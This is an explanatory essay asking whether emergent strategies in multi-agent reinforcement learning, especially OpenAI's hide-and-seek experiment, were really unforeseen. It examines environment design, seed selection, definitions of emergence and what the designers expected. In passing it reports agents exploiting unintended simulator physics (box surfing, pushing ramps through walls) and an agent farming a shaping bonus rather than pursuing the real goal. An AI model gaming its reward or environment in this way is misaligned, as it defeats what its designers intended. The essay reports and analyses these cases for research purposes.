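# Were emergent multi-agent behaviours really unforeseen? Environment design, selective reporting and predictions made in advance

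## What are the famous results, and how are such agents trained?

Researchers who train several computer programs together, in a game or a simulated market, have often reported that the programs developed strategies nobody had written into them, which is called emergent behaviour. Some have also reported strategies that they had not foreseen. The best-known claim of this kind comes from OpenAI, which trained two teams of simulated players at hide-and-seek and wrote that they found a series of strategies, "some of which we did not know our environment supported". The company also concluded that programs that keep adapting to one another may one day produce extremely complex and intelligent behaviour. Outsiders can't easily judge how surprising such results should be, because the people who reported the surprise also chose the rules, the objects and the scoring.

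Five kinds of case come up again and again:

- In hide-and-seek, the subject of *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), hiders and seekers play in a simulated physical world with objects they can move.
- In simulated wrestling and football, learning programs control jointed bodies and have to work out how to move as well as how to win.
- In team video games, such as Dota 2 and a version of Capture the Flag, groups of trained players compete in fast, crowded worlds.
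- Pricing algorithms set prices for rival sellers in a simulated market, and the worry is that they learn to keep prices high without any instruction to do so.
- Groups of language-model agents, programs that each run on a large language model of the kind behind chatbots, exchange messages in simulated societies or on real networks.

The game results date from 2017 to 2019. The first four kinds of case use reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and error, guided by a score. Language-model agents get most of their behaviour from their training text and from written instructions, so they need to be discussed separately.

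### A tag game with one box

A small invented game is enough to introduce the vocabulary. A single doorway connects a simulated hall to a side room. A chaser starts in the hall, eight steps from the doorway. A runner starts in the side room, directly behind a box exactly as wide as the doorway. The runner can wedge the box into the doorway with six pushes, but the box is too heavy for the chaser to move.

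The runner and the chaser are agents, which are programs that observe their surroundings and choose actions. Here, each can step in one of four directions or stand still. The environment is the simulated world they act in, including the hall, the doorway, the box and the rule about who can push it. An agent's policy is the learned rule that turns its observations into actions. In modern work the policy is usually a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network's numbers. An episode is one game from start to finish, which here lasts 100 steps or until the chaser tags the runner. The reward is the number that training is designed to maximise. The runner gets +1 for every step it stays free, and the chaser gets −1 for the same step.

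Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, set out the training loop for several agents. At each step every agent receives its own observation, which may show only part of the world, and its policy picks an action. The actions together move the environment into a new state, and the environment sends each agent a reward. After many episodes, the learning algorithm has shifted each policy towards the actions that led to higher totals. Designers usually define the total, called the return, as

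G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they come.

Blocking the door with the box is not directly rewarded in the tag game, meaning that no term of the reward refers to it, but it can still raise the runner's score. Suppose a practised chaser catches a runner on the open floor after 30 steps. With γ set to 1, the runner gets 30 points by fleeing, but 100 by wedging the box into the doorway, because the chaser can never get in. OpenAI likewise stressed that hide-and-seek contained "no explicit incentives" for touching objects. Such a statement describes the reward accurately but leaves open whether anyone could have guessed the behaviour. In the tag game, most people who read the rules would think of blocking the door within a minute.

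Settings unrelated to boxes can matter as much. With a discount factor γ of 0.8 instead of 1, fleeing for 30 steps earns a return of 4.99, while blocking the door for all 100 earns 5.00. That difference gives the runner almost nothing to learn from, so it might never learn to use the box. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, says that the agent's designer chooses γ, as well as the reward, and must choose it to reflect the behaviour they want.

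A rewarded behaviour also has to occur at least once before training can strengthen it. An untrained runner picks among its five actions at random, so the chance that it opens an episode with six pushes in a row is one in 5⁶, or 1 in 15,625. If the box is only two pushes from the doorway, the chance is 1 in 25. The odds get much worse once the runner has learned to flee. Murphy describes a simple way to keep an agent exploring, in which it usually takes the action it currently rates best but takes a random action with a small probability. If that probability is 10%, any particular action that goes against the runner's habit comes up 2% of the time. Six such pushes in a row then happen about once in 15 billion attempts, and two in a row once in 2,500. The designer's placement of the box therefore strongly affects whether the runner ever finds the trick.

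Designers have more open ways of helping, too. Many tasks pay out so rarely that a beginner gets no guidance at all, and reward shaping is the usual remedy: extra reward for intermediate steps, added to make the main objective easier to learn. In the tag game the designer might pay the runner a little for touching the box. This can backfire. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that earns a bonus for contact with the ball and may learn to touch it over and over instead of trying to win. There is a known way round the problem, which is to pay for progress and charge for its reversal. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ takes the form

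F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is a score the designer assigns to each state, for instance a higher number the closer the box is to the doorway. With γ at 1, a push towards the doorway earns exactly what a push back would cost, so shuffling the box to and fro earns nothing. Murphy reports a proof that shaping of this form changes the total reward only by a constant, which leaves the best policy where it was. It still makes that policy far easier to find, and it does so by writing the box into the reward.

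A curriculum, which is a schedule of training tasks usually ordered from easy to hard, has a similar effect without changing the reward. The designer could start the box one push from the doorway, wait until the runner reliably blocks the doorway, and then move the box back a square at a time. By the end the runner makes a sequence of six pushes that it would almost never have made by chance, but a viewer who sees only the last stage won't see the earlier stages that taught it.

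Designer scaffolding here means all the design choices that make a behaviour possible, easy to find or rewarding. In the tag game, it includes the box, its width and starting place, the rule that the chaser cannot push it, the discount factor, and any shaping or curriculum. A choice counts as scaffolding even if the designer did not have blocked doors in mind when making it.

### Learning against another learner

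The chaser is also learning. As its policy changes, so does the environment the runner faces, even though the designer has altered nothing.

The most common way to supply such an opponent is self-play, which means training an agent against current or earlier copies of itself. In the tag game, one network could learn both roles and play against its own past versions. Designers also choose the mix of opponents. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that OpenAI Five, a team of agents for the video game Dota 2, played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. The older versions were there to prevent what the paper calls strategy collapse, in which an agent forgets how to play against other opponents because it needs only a few tricks to beat its immediate predecessor.

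Self-play can produce a sequence of lessons that nobody planned. Early in training, the chaser moves at random, so the runner scores nearly 100 points by fleeing and gains almost nothing from using the box. As the chaser improves, the return from fleeing drops to 30, which gives the runner a reason to block the door. Once the runner does so, following it around no longer works for the chaser, which has to reach the side room before the box closes it. A runner that waits three steps before it starts pushing then does worse.

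Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, named such a sequence an autocurriculum, meaning new challenges that arise because the other agents keep learning. They open with the board game Go. A lone player who has to surround as much territory as possible with black stones places them along the edge of the board and then has nothing left to learn. With an opponent playing white stones, the same board has kept people busy for thousands of years. On their account, the opponent also solves part of the exploration problem, since an agent whose old habits stop working has to try something else, with no need for extra randomness.

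Leibo and colleagues suggest that curricula of this kind can emerge "without any need for environmental engineering". This is true of the tag game in the sense that no one wrote down the order of the stages, but the available stages were fixed from the start. The runner wins the race to the doorway because its six pushes take less time than the chaser's eight steps, and after that neither side has anything new to learn. If the chaser started five steps away, it would win. Leibo and colleagues also note that in a game like rock-paper-scissors, two learners can cycle through the same three strategies for ever. They limit the prospect of continuing novelty to games with an enormous space of strategies, such as Go and chess.

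### Where surprise can be inflated

A learned behaviour can look more surprising than it was if the environment's design made it likely, if researchers reported only selected runs, or if they described the behaviour only after seeing it.

The tag game is an extreme case of prepared design because its one loose object exactly fits its one gap. Researchers usually test for prepared design with an ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one component to see what depended on it. In the tag game, one could let the chaser push the box too, retrain both agents, and see whether the runner still blocks the door. If it doesn't, the behaviour depended on the pushing rule. An ablation can't show what the designer expected, though, because a component can be essential without anyone having noticed. The tag game is also too small to show how much prepared design explains in larger worlds. A physics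 simulator with many objects allows more combinations than a person can list, and OpenAI said that agents quite often exploit an environment or its physics in ways the builders did not intend. So prepared design could account for nearly all of the surprise in one experiment and little of it in another.

The choice of which runs to report matters because results vary by chance. Training uses random numbers throughout, and the seed is the number that fixes them for one run, so different seeds give independent repeats of the same experiment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that "a single lucky seed is not evidence". In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), researchers trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running task, changing only the seed, and then split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed significantly on a standard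 statistical test (p = 0.0016). The same researchers complained that it was "not uncommon" for papers to report only the best few of several runs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a later calculation for a benchmark of Atari video games, which found that researchers who compare methods on five runs per game will, more than half the time, see an improvement where there is none.

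These findings are about scores, and the kinds of behaviour that agents learn may vary more or less than scores do. Still, even a rare behaviour is likely to appear at least once if a researcher trains enough runs. If the runner learns to block the door in only one training run out of ten, a researcher who trains it with 20 seeds has an 88% chance of seeing it do so at least once. A video of that run would look the same as a video from an experiment in which every run produced the behaviour.

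The way a result is described afterwards can make it seem more surprising without any change to the experiment. OpenAI had written that it did not know its environment supported *some* of the strategies. KDnuggets, a data-science news site, covered the work in *OpenAI Tried to Train AI Agents to Play Hide-And-Seek* (2019), with a headline describing the makers as "Shocked by What They Learned". The article makes the milder point that the strategies were not part of the initial incentives, which is also true of the blocked door in the tag game. The choice of words for a behaviour can also have this effect. If a runner pushes a box into a gap by taking the same step six times, someone who has watched the video may call it building a fort, which suggests a plan and makes the result sound harder to foresee. To check how surprising the result was, one would want a prediction baseline, a record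 made before training of which behaviours people expected and how strongly.

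## What does it mean to call a behaviour unforeseen?

A record of earlier expectations can only test a clear claim, and the word "emergent" covers several claims at once. It did not begin as a report of surprise. The philosopher Mill distinguished effects that simply add up, as mechanical forces do, from effects that are new in kind, as in chemistry, and Lewes later coined "emergent" for the new kind. People who write about learning agents use it for at least four things:

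- A behaviour is not directly rewarded if no term of the reward names it.
- It is unintended if the designers did not want it or did not build the environment to produce it.
- It is unpredicted if a named group did not expect it before training.
- It is unpredictable if no informed observer could have expected it without running the system.

OpenAI's remarks about its agents touch on three of these meanings. The remark that agents had no explicit incentive to touch objects is about the reward, and the one about agents exploiting their environments is about intention. The admission about strategies OpenAI had not known of comes closest to "unpredicted", with OpenAI as the group that did not predict them. OpenAI does not say in these remarks that nobody could have known, though a reader could easily get that impression.

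The four claims come apart in simple cases. Suppose the designer of the tag game made the box exactly as wide as the doorway because they wanted the runner to block it. Blocking is then intended but still not directly rewarded. Murphy's football agent, which touches the ball over and over to collect a bonus, does something its designer did not want, but anyone who has read Murphy would predict it. (The bonus also rewards it directly, so an unintended behaviour need not be an unrewarded one.)

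A predictable behaviour can also surprise its designer. Ronald and Sipper, in *Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life*, imagine an engineer who builds a face scanner for a city hall. It recognises 98.5% of faces in the laboratory but only 2.3% on its first day at the entrance, because the lighting there is different. The engineer did not expect the failure, but a colleague who asked about the lights might have predicted it. Designers also sometimes want unpredictable behaviour, as in a program that rolls dice.

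Claims that a behaviour was unrewarded, unintended, unexpected or unpredictable each need different evidence. Anyone can check the reward by reading the code, and design notes are evidence of what the designers intended. Only a record from before training can properly show that a group did not expect a behaviour. Even a perfect record of this kind is weak evidence of what better-informed people would have expected. A laboratory's own surprise therefore can't establish that a behaviour was unpredictable, because that is a claim about every informed observer.

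Writing on language models uses the word in another way. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) quotes a definition by Wei and colleagues, who call an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that nobody can predict it "by simply extrapolating" from the small ones. Extrapolation fails for such an ability, but another forecasting method might still succeed.

### A test that needs a surprised observer

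Researchers in artificial life, a field that builds lifelike systems in software and hardware, were arguing about the word "emergence" long before hide-and-seek. In *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère complained that researchers used it too freely, sometimes as an excuse for not explaining what they had seen. They proposed a test that borrows from Alan Turing's test for intelligence by relying on a judge instead of a definition. They also set it out in the 1999 journal article *Design, Observation, Surprise! A Test of Emergence*. The test has three conditions.

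1. Design: the designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its parts, in a language L1.
2. Observation: the observer knows this design fully, but describes what the running system does as a whole, in a language L2.
3. Surprise: L1 and L2 are different languages, and the causal link between the programmed interactions and the observed behaviour is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

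One of their examples is Langton's ant, a simulated insect on a grid of black and white cells. The ant moves one cell forward and checks the colour of its new cell. If the cell is black, the ant paints it white and turns left; if it is white, the ant paints it black and turns right. These rules are the whole design, so L1 has words only for single moves, colours and turns. Over tens of thousands of moves, an observer sees the ant build a "highway", a repeating pattern of fixed width that extends indefinitely in one direction. "Highway" belongs to L2 because nothing in the rules refers to a pattern or a direction of travel. Someone who knows the rules still can't see why they should lead to a highway, so the ant passes the test.

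The second condition matters for the famous game results because it excludes the surprise of people who don't know the rules. A reader who sees a clip of simulated players moving boxes, without knowing what the players could do or what earned them points, is like the audience at a magic show. Ronald and colleagues also make the comparison with magic and, because people are so easily surprised, ask how hard the observer has to work to connect the two descriptions and whether making the connection removes the surprise.

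A wall-following robot fails the test. Its program combines two simple behaviours, avoiding obstacles and seeking walls, which together keep it moving alongside a wall. Steels, who had described the robot earlier, called this emergent because the robot does not sense its distance from the wall as a separate category. Ronald and colleagues disagree because anyone who knows the two behaviours can readily work out the result. The blocked doorway in the tag game fails for the same reason. Although "blocking the door" is a phrase from L2 and the rules cover only steps, pushes and widths, the link between them is obvious.

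Learning makes the test harder to apply, because the designer no longer writes the behaviour in L1. In *Surprise versus unsurprise*, Ronald and Sipper (2001) consider robots whose controllers come from simulated evolution, where a fitness function scores each candidate much as a reward scores an agent. They point out that designers usually write the fitness function in the language of observation. A designer who scores robots on avoiding obstacles has already named the behaviour, and can only be surprised by how the robots do it, or that evolution produced it at all. Ronald and Sipper still count evolved robots as emergent, because the evolutionary process itself is surprising. This seems generous, since it would let almost any successful learning system pass, including a runner that has merely learned to run away.

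### Patterns that only a simulation reveals

In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) defines emergence without reference to an observer's surprise. He considers a system made of small parts, with a rule, the microdynamic, that fixes how the parts change from one moment to the next. A large-scale property of the system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the microdynamic and the external conditions, "but only by simulation", which means applying the rule repeatedly and seeing what happens. The external conditions include the starting state and any accidents along the way.

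His main example is the Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive, and a living cell survives if two or three were. The future of some patterns is easy to work out. A glider, made of five living cells, returns to its original shape every four steps, having moved one cell diagonally, so it will keep moving for ever across an empty grid. Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, throws out debris and gliders in all directions. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it grows without limit is to run it. After 1,103 steps it settles into a stable state that fits into a region of 51 by 109 cells.

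This would be weakly emergent even if it surprised nobody. Bedau says weak emergence depends on which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them. An imaginary calculator of unlimited speed would reach step 1,103 sooner than a person, but it would have to go through the same steps. Bedau's later paper *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?* (2008) defends this view against the charge that calling something emergent only reflects ignorance of a simpler explanation. It locates weak emergence in the causal structure itself, which is complicated in a particular way whoever is looking at it.

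A weakly emergent result can therefore be one that everybody expects. Bedau asks whether a random starting pattern in the Game of Life will produce a glider within 100 steps. For most patterns, the only way to find out is to run a simulation. But people who have watched many random patterns know that most produce gliders quickly, and would rightly expect the next one to do the same. A result can also be unexpected without being weakly emergent. A designer who set the tag game's discount factor to 0.8 might be baffled when the runner never learned to use the box, though they could have worked out why with a line of arithmetic.

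Under Bedau's definition, most of the detailed history of any training run is likely to be weakly emergent, including the dull parts. The external conditions would include the random numbers that the seed fixes. One can work out on paper that blocking the door beats fleeing, but probably not whether the runner will discover this under seed 7, or in which episode. Bedau accepts that his notion is broad and that even a knife's ability to slice bread might qualify. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, would narrow it by also requiring the large-scale states to be compressible, meaning that a description much shorter than a full list of their details captures them, as "a glider moving diagonally" does. This narrower definition could still include patterns that everyone expected.

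Bedau knows of no proof that the R pentomino's fate can't be predicted by a shortcut, and relies on nobody having found one. The claim that nobody could have worked out a learned strategy on paper rests on the same kind of evidence, but usually far fewer people have looked for a shortcut. It also isn't always clear what counts as running the system. A designer who first trains a small version and sees the box trick there has simulated something, though not the experiment in question.

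"Weakly emergent" also has a psychological sense, so readers should check which meaning an author intends. *Varieties of Emergence*, a philosophical paper that cites Bedau with approval, calls a phenomenon weakly emergent when truths about it are "unexpected given the principles governing the low-level domain". This definition again raises the question of whose expectations count.

### Whose surprise, and when?

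Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, put the observer into the mathematics. Their subject is open-endedness, the capacity of a system to go on producing things that are new and interesting. The system turns out a sequence of artifacts, which for a training run might be the policies saved at successive points. An observer who has seen the artifacts up to time t uses them to predict the one that will appear at a later time T. The loss, written ℓ(t, T), measures how wrong that prediction is. The system shows novelty for this observer if

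for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

where E stands for the average over chance, which one could estimate by running identical copies of the system. In words, however far ahead the observer looks with what they know now, something even harder to predict lies further on. The system is learnable if

for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

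so that seeing more of the history always improves the prediction. A system is open-ended for an observer if and only if it meets both conditions.

Each condition excludes some systems. A television showing random static is learnable, because the observer learns the statistics of the static, but it then offers nothing new. If someone keeps switching to arbitrary new channels, each one may be novel, but earlier channels don't help the observer with the next. The tag game fails on novelty because it soon has nothing new to teach. The same can happen in much larger systems. Hughes and colleagues report that the novelty of AdA, an agent trained on a space of 25 billion task variants, starts to level off after about a month of training.

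Open-endedness is a property of a whole sequence, so a single striking strategy can't establish it. The loss is the useful part for judging a single behaviour, because it measures how surprising the behaviour is to a specific observer at a specific time.

An obvious objection is that such a measure describes the observer rather than the system. Simulated flocking supports this objection. In 1987 Reynolds published a program in which each bird follows three rules: avoid crowding its neighbours, match their heading, and stay close to them. The flock parts around obstacles and closes up again on the other side, and at the time people took it as a clear case of emergence. By 1999 the birds were still following the same three rules, but Ronald and colleagues thought that flocking might no longer pass their test, because the technique had become so common in computer graphics that it surprised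 nobody. Hughes and colleagues give a more extreme example: an oracle that already knows the best possible strategy for Go and measures programs by how often they beat it. Such an oracle would find nothing new in AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play Go at a superhuman level.

These cases show that surprise depends on the observer and the time as well as the system, so a claim of surprise should say who was surprised and when. Flocking surprised people in 1987 but not in 1999, and their later familiarity doesn't change the earlier fact. Hughes and colleagues argue that the claim becomes objective once the observer is specified, and that experimenters can measure it by how well people predict the system. They link this to the economist Shackle's concept of potential surprise, which is how surprised a person would be by an outcome if they still saw the world as they do now.

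Some invented numbers for the tag game show how this works. The observer's loss is −log₂ p, where p is the probability they gave to what then happened. Someone who reads the rules and gives door-blocking a probability of 80% has a loss of 0.3 bits when the runner blocks the door. A sceptic who gave it 5% has a loss of 4.3 bits. After watching several runs, the sceptic might go up to 95%, and the loss on the next blocked door would drop to 0.07 bits. The fading that the objector complains of happens because the sceptic learns, and the loss on the first prediction is still 4.3 bits. To calculate that loss later, someone must have written down the 5% at the time. Ronald and colleagues suggested that an observer who defines emergence by broken expectations should document those expectations first.

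Familiarity doesn't remove every kind of surprise. Ronald and Sipper describe an imaginary cleaning robot, produced by simulated evolution, that picks up 72% of the rubbish it finds. Its engineer can't fully explain how it works and is amazed each time they think about it, even though they chose the method expecting it to succeed. Ronald and Sipper call this "unsurprising surprise" and compare it to planning one's own surprise party. Similarly, a laboratory that starts a large self-play experiment can be fairly sure that the agents will do something unplanned without being able to say what. Such a vague forecast would nearly always come true, so it wouldn't show whether anyone could have foreseen a particular strategy.

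The choice of observer remains a weak point. Nothing would surprise the Go oracle and nearly everything would surprise a complete novice, so anyone who picks the observer after seeing the results can get whichever answer they like. Hughes and colleagues require that the observer's loss function be fixed without any knowledge of the system, and it makes sense to choose the observer under the same rule. They leave open whether all reasonable observers would eventually agree. The people who built the game are the right observers for deciding whether OpenAI was surprised, but people who know the rules and have experience with similar games, and haven't seen the runs, should judge whether the behaviour was foreseeable.

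## What did the hide-and-seek designers build in, and what did they expect?

OpenAI published the rules of its hide-and-seek game in detail, so anyone can examine which rules each of the agents' strategies needed. What the designers expected is recorded only in a few sentences in the paper and some remarks to journalists, all from after the training.

### The rules of the game

An episode lasts 240 steps and takes place in a square arena inside a physics simulator, which is software that calculates how solid objects push, slide and collide. Each team has one to three agents. The arena contains randomly generated rooms and walls, which are fixed, and boxes and ramps, which can be moved. There are two ramps, and at least three of the boxes are elongated. The seekers can't move for the first 96 steps, or 40% of the episode. During this preparation phase, the hiders can run away or rearrange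 the arena.

An agent can move itself, grab an object in front of it, or lock an object in place. Once an agent has locked something, only its own team can unlock it. (Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, an article from late 2019, describes locking as something only the hiders could do, but the paper gives the action to both teams.)

No agent scores during the preparation phase. In each of the remaining 144 steps, every hider gets +1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and every seeker gets the opposite. An agent that goes too far outside the play area gets a penalty of 10.

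This reward has no term for objects, but it depends entirely on lines of sight, which boxes can block. The hiders also share the reward, so the whole team loses a point if even one of them is visible. A shelter with room for everyone is therefore worth more than a good hiding place for one.

The agents also had help with perception. Their input was a list of the objects in view, with facts about each, rather than a camera image, so they never had to learn what a box looks like. During training, a second network estimated how many more points an agent could expect, and OpenAI gave this network information about objects and agents that were out of sight. The policies themselves did not get this information, but better estimates make it easier to tell which actions were good.

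The objects alone did not lead agents to build anything. OpenAI also trained agents in the same environment but rewarded them for reaching states they had rarely visited. In one version the reward depended only on where the boxes were, so an agent could earn it by moving boxes to new places. These agents seemed to push objects around aimlessly, while the hide-and-seek agents built shelters. OpenAI took this as evidence that competition is better than rewarding novelty at producing skills that people would recognise and care about. It is also evidence that the choice of game contributed a lot, since a game about staying out of sight gives agents a use for walls.

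The penalty for leaving the play area looks like a repair. Packt Hub, a technology news site, repeats OpenAI's captions to videos of odd behaviour. According to one caption, hiders who faced no such penalty learned in rare cases to take a box and run away with it endlessly. The designers had therefore watched agents play at least one version of the game without it. OpenAI wrote that there were "many lessons learned along the way", and Baker, who led the project, told Benson, in *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek*, that the team had gained "a lot of intuition and tools for building environments". He also told Benson that the agents had learned with very little human supervision. That fairly describes the reward, but it leaves out the work that went into the arena.

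### Six strategies

The table lists the strategies in the order they appeared. The running totals come from *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, except for the last, which comes from Quanta Magazine.

| Strategy | Episodes so far | What the agents did | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | From the start | Hiders fled and seekers pursued them | The reward for visibility |
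| Forts | 25 million | Hiders moved boxes together or against walls and locked them | Movable boxes, locks, preparation phase |
| Ramp use | 100 million | Seekers pushed a ramp up to a fort, climbed it and jumped in | Ramps, forts open at the top |
| Ramp defence | 110 million | Hiders took the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them | Locks that only one team can undo, preparation phase |
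| Box surfing | 380 million | Seekers climbed a locked ramp onto a box and rode the box to the fort | Ramps that still work when locked, an unlocked box, the rule for how agents move |
| Surf defence | 458 million | Hiders locked the boxes before the seekers could use them | Locks that only one team can undo, preparation phase |

The totals are approximate. Elsewhere the paper reports that ramp defence appeared after 132.3 million episodes, and Quanta Magazine reports that box surfing appeared after almost 390 million. The agents still had a great deal of practice, since 458 million episodes of 240 steps each come to about 110 billion steps. Benson reports that the games took five days, with about 4,000 running in parallel.

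The reward almost directly explains the running and chasing. Hiders get points for staying out of sight, and seekers get points for keeping them in view.

Forts depend on more of the design. A hider behind a fixed wall is safe only until a seeker walks round it, so it needs cover on every open side, which movable boxes can provide. Moving an elongated box covers more of a gap than moving a square one the same distance, and every episode had at least three elongated boxes. The preparation phase gives the hiders 96 steps to build, with nobody chasing them and no points to lose. Without it, they would have to build in front of the seekers, losing a point for every step in view, and a half-built fort would help very little. Seekers cannot unlock the boxes that hiders have locked, so they cannot drag the fort apart, and a sound fort can hold for all 144 scoring steps.

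Forts have no roof, so a seeker can use a ramp to get over walls that are too high to climb unaided. Every episode had two ramps, and climbing is their only obvious use in this kind of game. Before the hiders built forts, seekers had little to gain from using a ramp. Afterwards, a seeker that got over the wall could turn a run of −1 rewards into a run of +1 rewards. The seekers still took another 75 million episodes to learn this, three times as long as the hiders had needed to discover forts. A seeker has to bring the ramp to the right spot, at the right angle, and then climb it, and most of the steps towards that earn no reward.

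The hiders learned to deal with the ramps only 10 million episodes later. They already knew how to move and lock objects, and the preparation phase let them reach the ramps first. Quanta Magazine shows them either pulling the ramps inside their fort or locking them far away. Locking the ramps far away works because the seekers can't undo the hiders' locks. If they could, they would only have to walk farther to get a ramp.

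In surf defence, the hiders again use the preparation phase to lock objects the seekers could use against them, this time boxes instead of ramps. Someone who had seen ramp defence and then seekers riding on boxes could have guessed this response without knowing anything about machine learning. The hiders still took 78 million episodes to learn it, perhaps because an arena has more boxes than ramps and they had to lock the boxes before the seekers started to move.

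Most of the sequence of strategies therefore follows from a few design choices: boxes that block sight, ramps that let agents climb over boxes, locks that only the team that set them can undo, and a head start for the hiders. Box surfing is harder to predict from the rules.

### How box surfing works

The hiders had pushed the ramps to the edge of the arena, far from the fort, and locked them in place, but agents could still climb them. The seekers learned to bring an unlocked box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp and step onto the box. A seeker standing on the box then grabbed it and moved towards the hiders, and the box moved with it. The seeker was high enough to see over walls on the way and to get into the fort.

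Nobody could do this with a real box. It worked in the simulator because of how agents move. They have no legs or wheels. When an agent's policy chooses to move, the simulator applies a force directly to the agent's body, and it does so whether or not the agent is touching the ground. Grabbing ties the agent to the box. If the agent has mass m, the box has mass M, the movement force is F and the friction between the box and the floor is f, the two of them accelerate together according to

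(m + M)a = F − f

so the box slides along whenever F is larger than the friction.

A person standing on a real box can only push themselves forward by pushing backward on whatever is under their feet, which is the box. The person gets F, the box gets −F, and the sum for the pair is

F − F = 0

which leaves nothing to drive them across the floor. (By jerking about, a person might shuffle the box a little way, because friction resists slow movements and sudden ones differently, but they couldn't glide across a room.) The simulated agent escapes this because the force on it comes from nowhere, and nothing receives the opposite push.

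The paper lists box surfing among cases in which agents exploited "small inaccuracies" in the environment's design. Quanta Magazine presents it more favourably, as a more innovative use of tools than the programmers had imagined. The article also says that the simulator ruled out real-world impossibilities, such as walking through walls. The simulator did prevent that, but it allowed box surfing, which is also impossible in the real world and which the agents relied on.

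Anyone who tried to predict the agents' behaviour from everyday experience would have dismissed box surfing, because in everyday life you can't drag the thing you are standing on. The designers, however, had written the rule that moves the agents, the grab action and the lock, and they knew that seekers could climb ramps. They apparently never put these facts together. Ronald and colleagues proposed a standard in which an observer knows the full design and still can't see how it leads to the behaviour. Box surfing has the best case of the six by that standard, but not an overwhelming one, because one sentence about the movement force is enough to make the trick look obvious. Someone who had asked before training what an agent could do once it was standing on a box might have worked it out.

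Agents also found tricks other than box surfing. Benson describes agents that got rid of the ramps by pushing them through the outer walls at certain angles. According to the captions in Packt Hub's article, seekers found they could launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

The count of six depends partly on which flaws the designers removed. They stopped hiders from running off with boxes by penalising agents that left the area. They could have stopped box surfing just as simply, by letting the movement force work only when an agent was on the ground, but they left it in, and the hiders then had another strategy to defend against. Without surfing, the seekers might have found some other way past locked ramps, or the published sequence might have ended at ramp defence.

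There is a case for treating box surfing as more than a bug. An agent learns from its environment and can't tell which regularities the designers intended. Discovering that a grabbed box moves with its rider, and combining this with a ramp on the far side of the arena, is the same sort of achievement whether or not a real box would behave that way. This is a good argument about what the agents learned, but it does little to show that the behaviour was hard to foresee, since the designers may have been surprised mostly because they misunderstood their own simulator.

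### What the designers remembered expecting

The team wrote that it had "originally believed" ramp defence would be the last stage and was surprised when two more followed. Baker told Benson in September 2019 that the team was "probably the most surprised" by box surfing, and he told Quanta Magazine that they had not expected it. These statements are consistent, and they are slightly awkward for the team because they admit that it overlooked a property of its own simulator. But a surprising result makes a better story than an expected one, so the team also had good reason to mention it.

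The accounts of the earlier stages are less consistent. Quanta Magazine says in one passage that the first four strategies did not surprise the team, but in another it lists only hiding, chasing and building forts as the team's predictions, leaving out ramp use and ramp defence. Both passages are a journalist's paraphrase, so it is hard to know how far to rely on their exact wording.

The shorter list may only have been meant as a sample, or both passages may be accurate, because a person can fail to predict something and still not be surprised by it. Suppose a member of the team had thought, before training, that there was a 40% chance of seekers learning to use ramps. They would not have predicted ramp use, because they thought it less likely than not. But when seekers did use ramps, that person's loss on the measure used earlier, −log₂ p, would have been only 1.3 bits, so they would not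 have been very surprised. We can't tell which reading is right without knowing what the team thought at the time, and none of the accounts refers to anything the team wrote down before training.

The environment offers some indirect evidence of what the designers expected. They put two ramps into every episode, and it is difficult to think of a reason unrelated to climbing. So they very probably had ramp use in mind as a possibility, even if the shorter list leaves it out. The same reasoning doesn't work for ramp defence, because locks are also useful for building forts, so their presence doesn't show that anyone had thought of hiders locking the ramps.

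It is also unclear when the team came to believe that ramp defence would be the final stage. "Originally" could mean before any training or partway through the experiment. Quanta Magazine's account suggests the latter, because it says that after the hiders had learned to deal with the ramps, the researchers suspected that the program had run its course. That would have been a natural conclusion, since the agents would have appeared to settle down. By the paper's main count, about 270 million episodes passed between ramp defence and box surfing, well over twice as many as the first four stages took altogether.

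The team's belief was a real expectation that turned out wrong, whenever they formed it, but it helps separate the predicted strategies from the unpredicted ones only if they formed it before training. In that case, the designers had a rough picture of the whole sequence up to ramp defence and had largely foreseen the first four stages. If they formed the belief after 110 million episodes, they had already seen all four strategies, so it is no evidence of whether they had foreseen them.

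Even OpenAI's admission that it had not known of "some" of the strategies is less precise than it looks, because "some" suggests at least two and only box surfing clearly qualifies. Surf defence qualifies only in the sense that nobody plans a defence against an attack they haven't imagined. It consists of locking boxes, which hiders had done since they built their first forts and which the designers certainly knew the environment allowed.

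Before the published runs, the designers had watched agents play earlier versions of the game and had fixed at least one problem as a result. If those earlier agents had already built forts, the team may have predicted forts because it had seen them. That would be a good basis for a forecast, but it would not show that anyone could have foreseen forts from the rules alone.

### The fort that did not appear

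An appendix to the paper describes a variant in which the hiders had food to protect. The designers expected the hiders to build a large fort, but they trapped the seekers instead.

This is the clearest case in the project of a stated expectation that failed. The designers had a particular structure in mind, and the agents solved the problem in a different way. The belief about ramp defence concerned only where the sequence would stop, and didn't name any behaviour that would or would not follow. The result here also doesn't obviously depend on a flaw in the simulator. Shutting someone in a pen is physically quite ordinary, and both the fort and the pen put a barrier between the seekers and the food.

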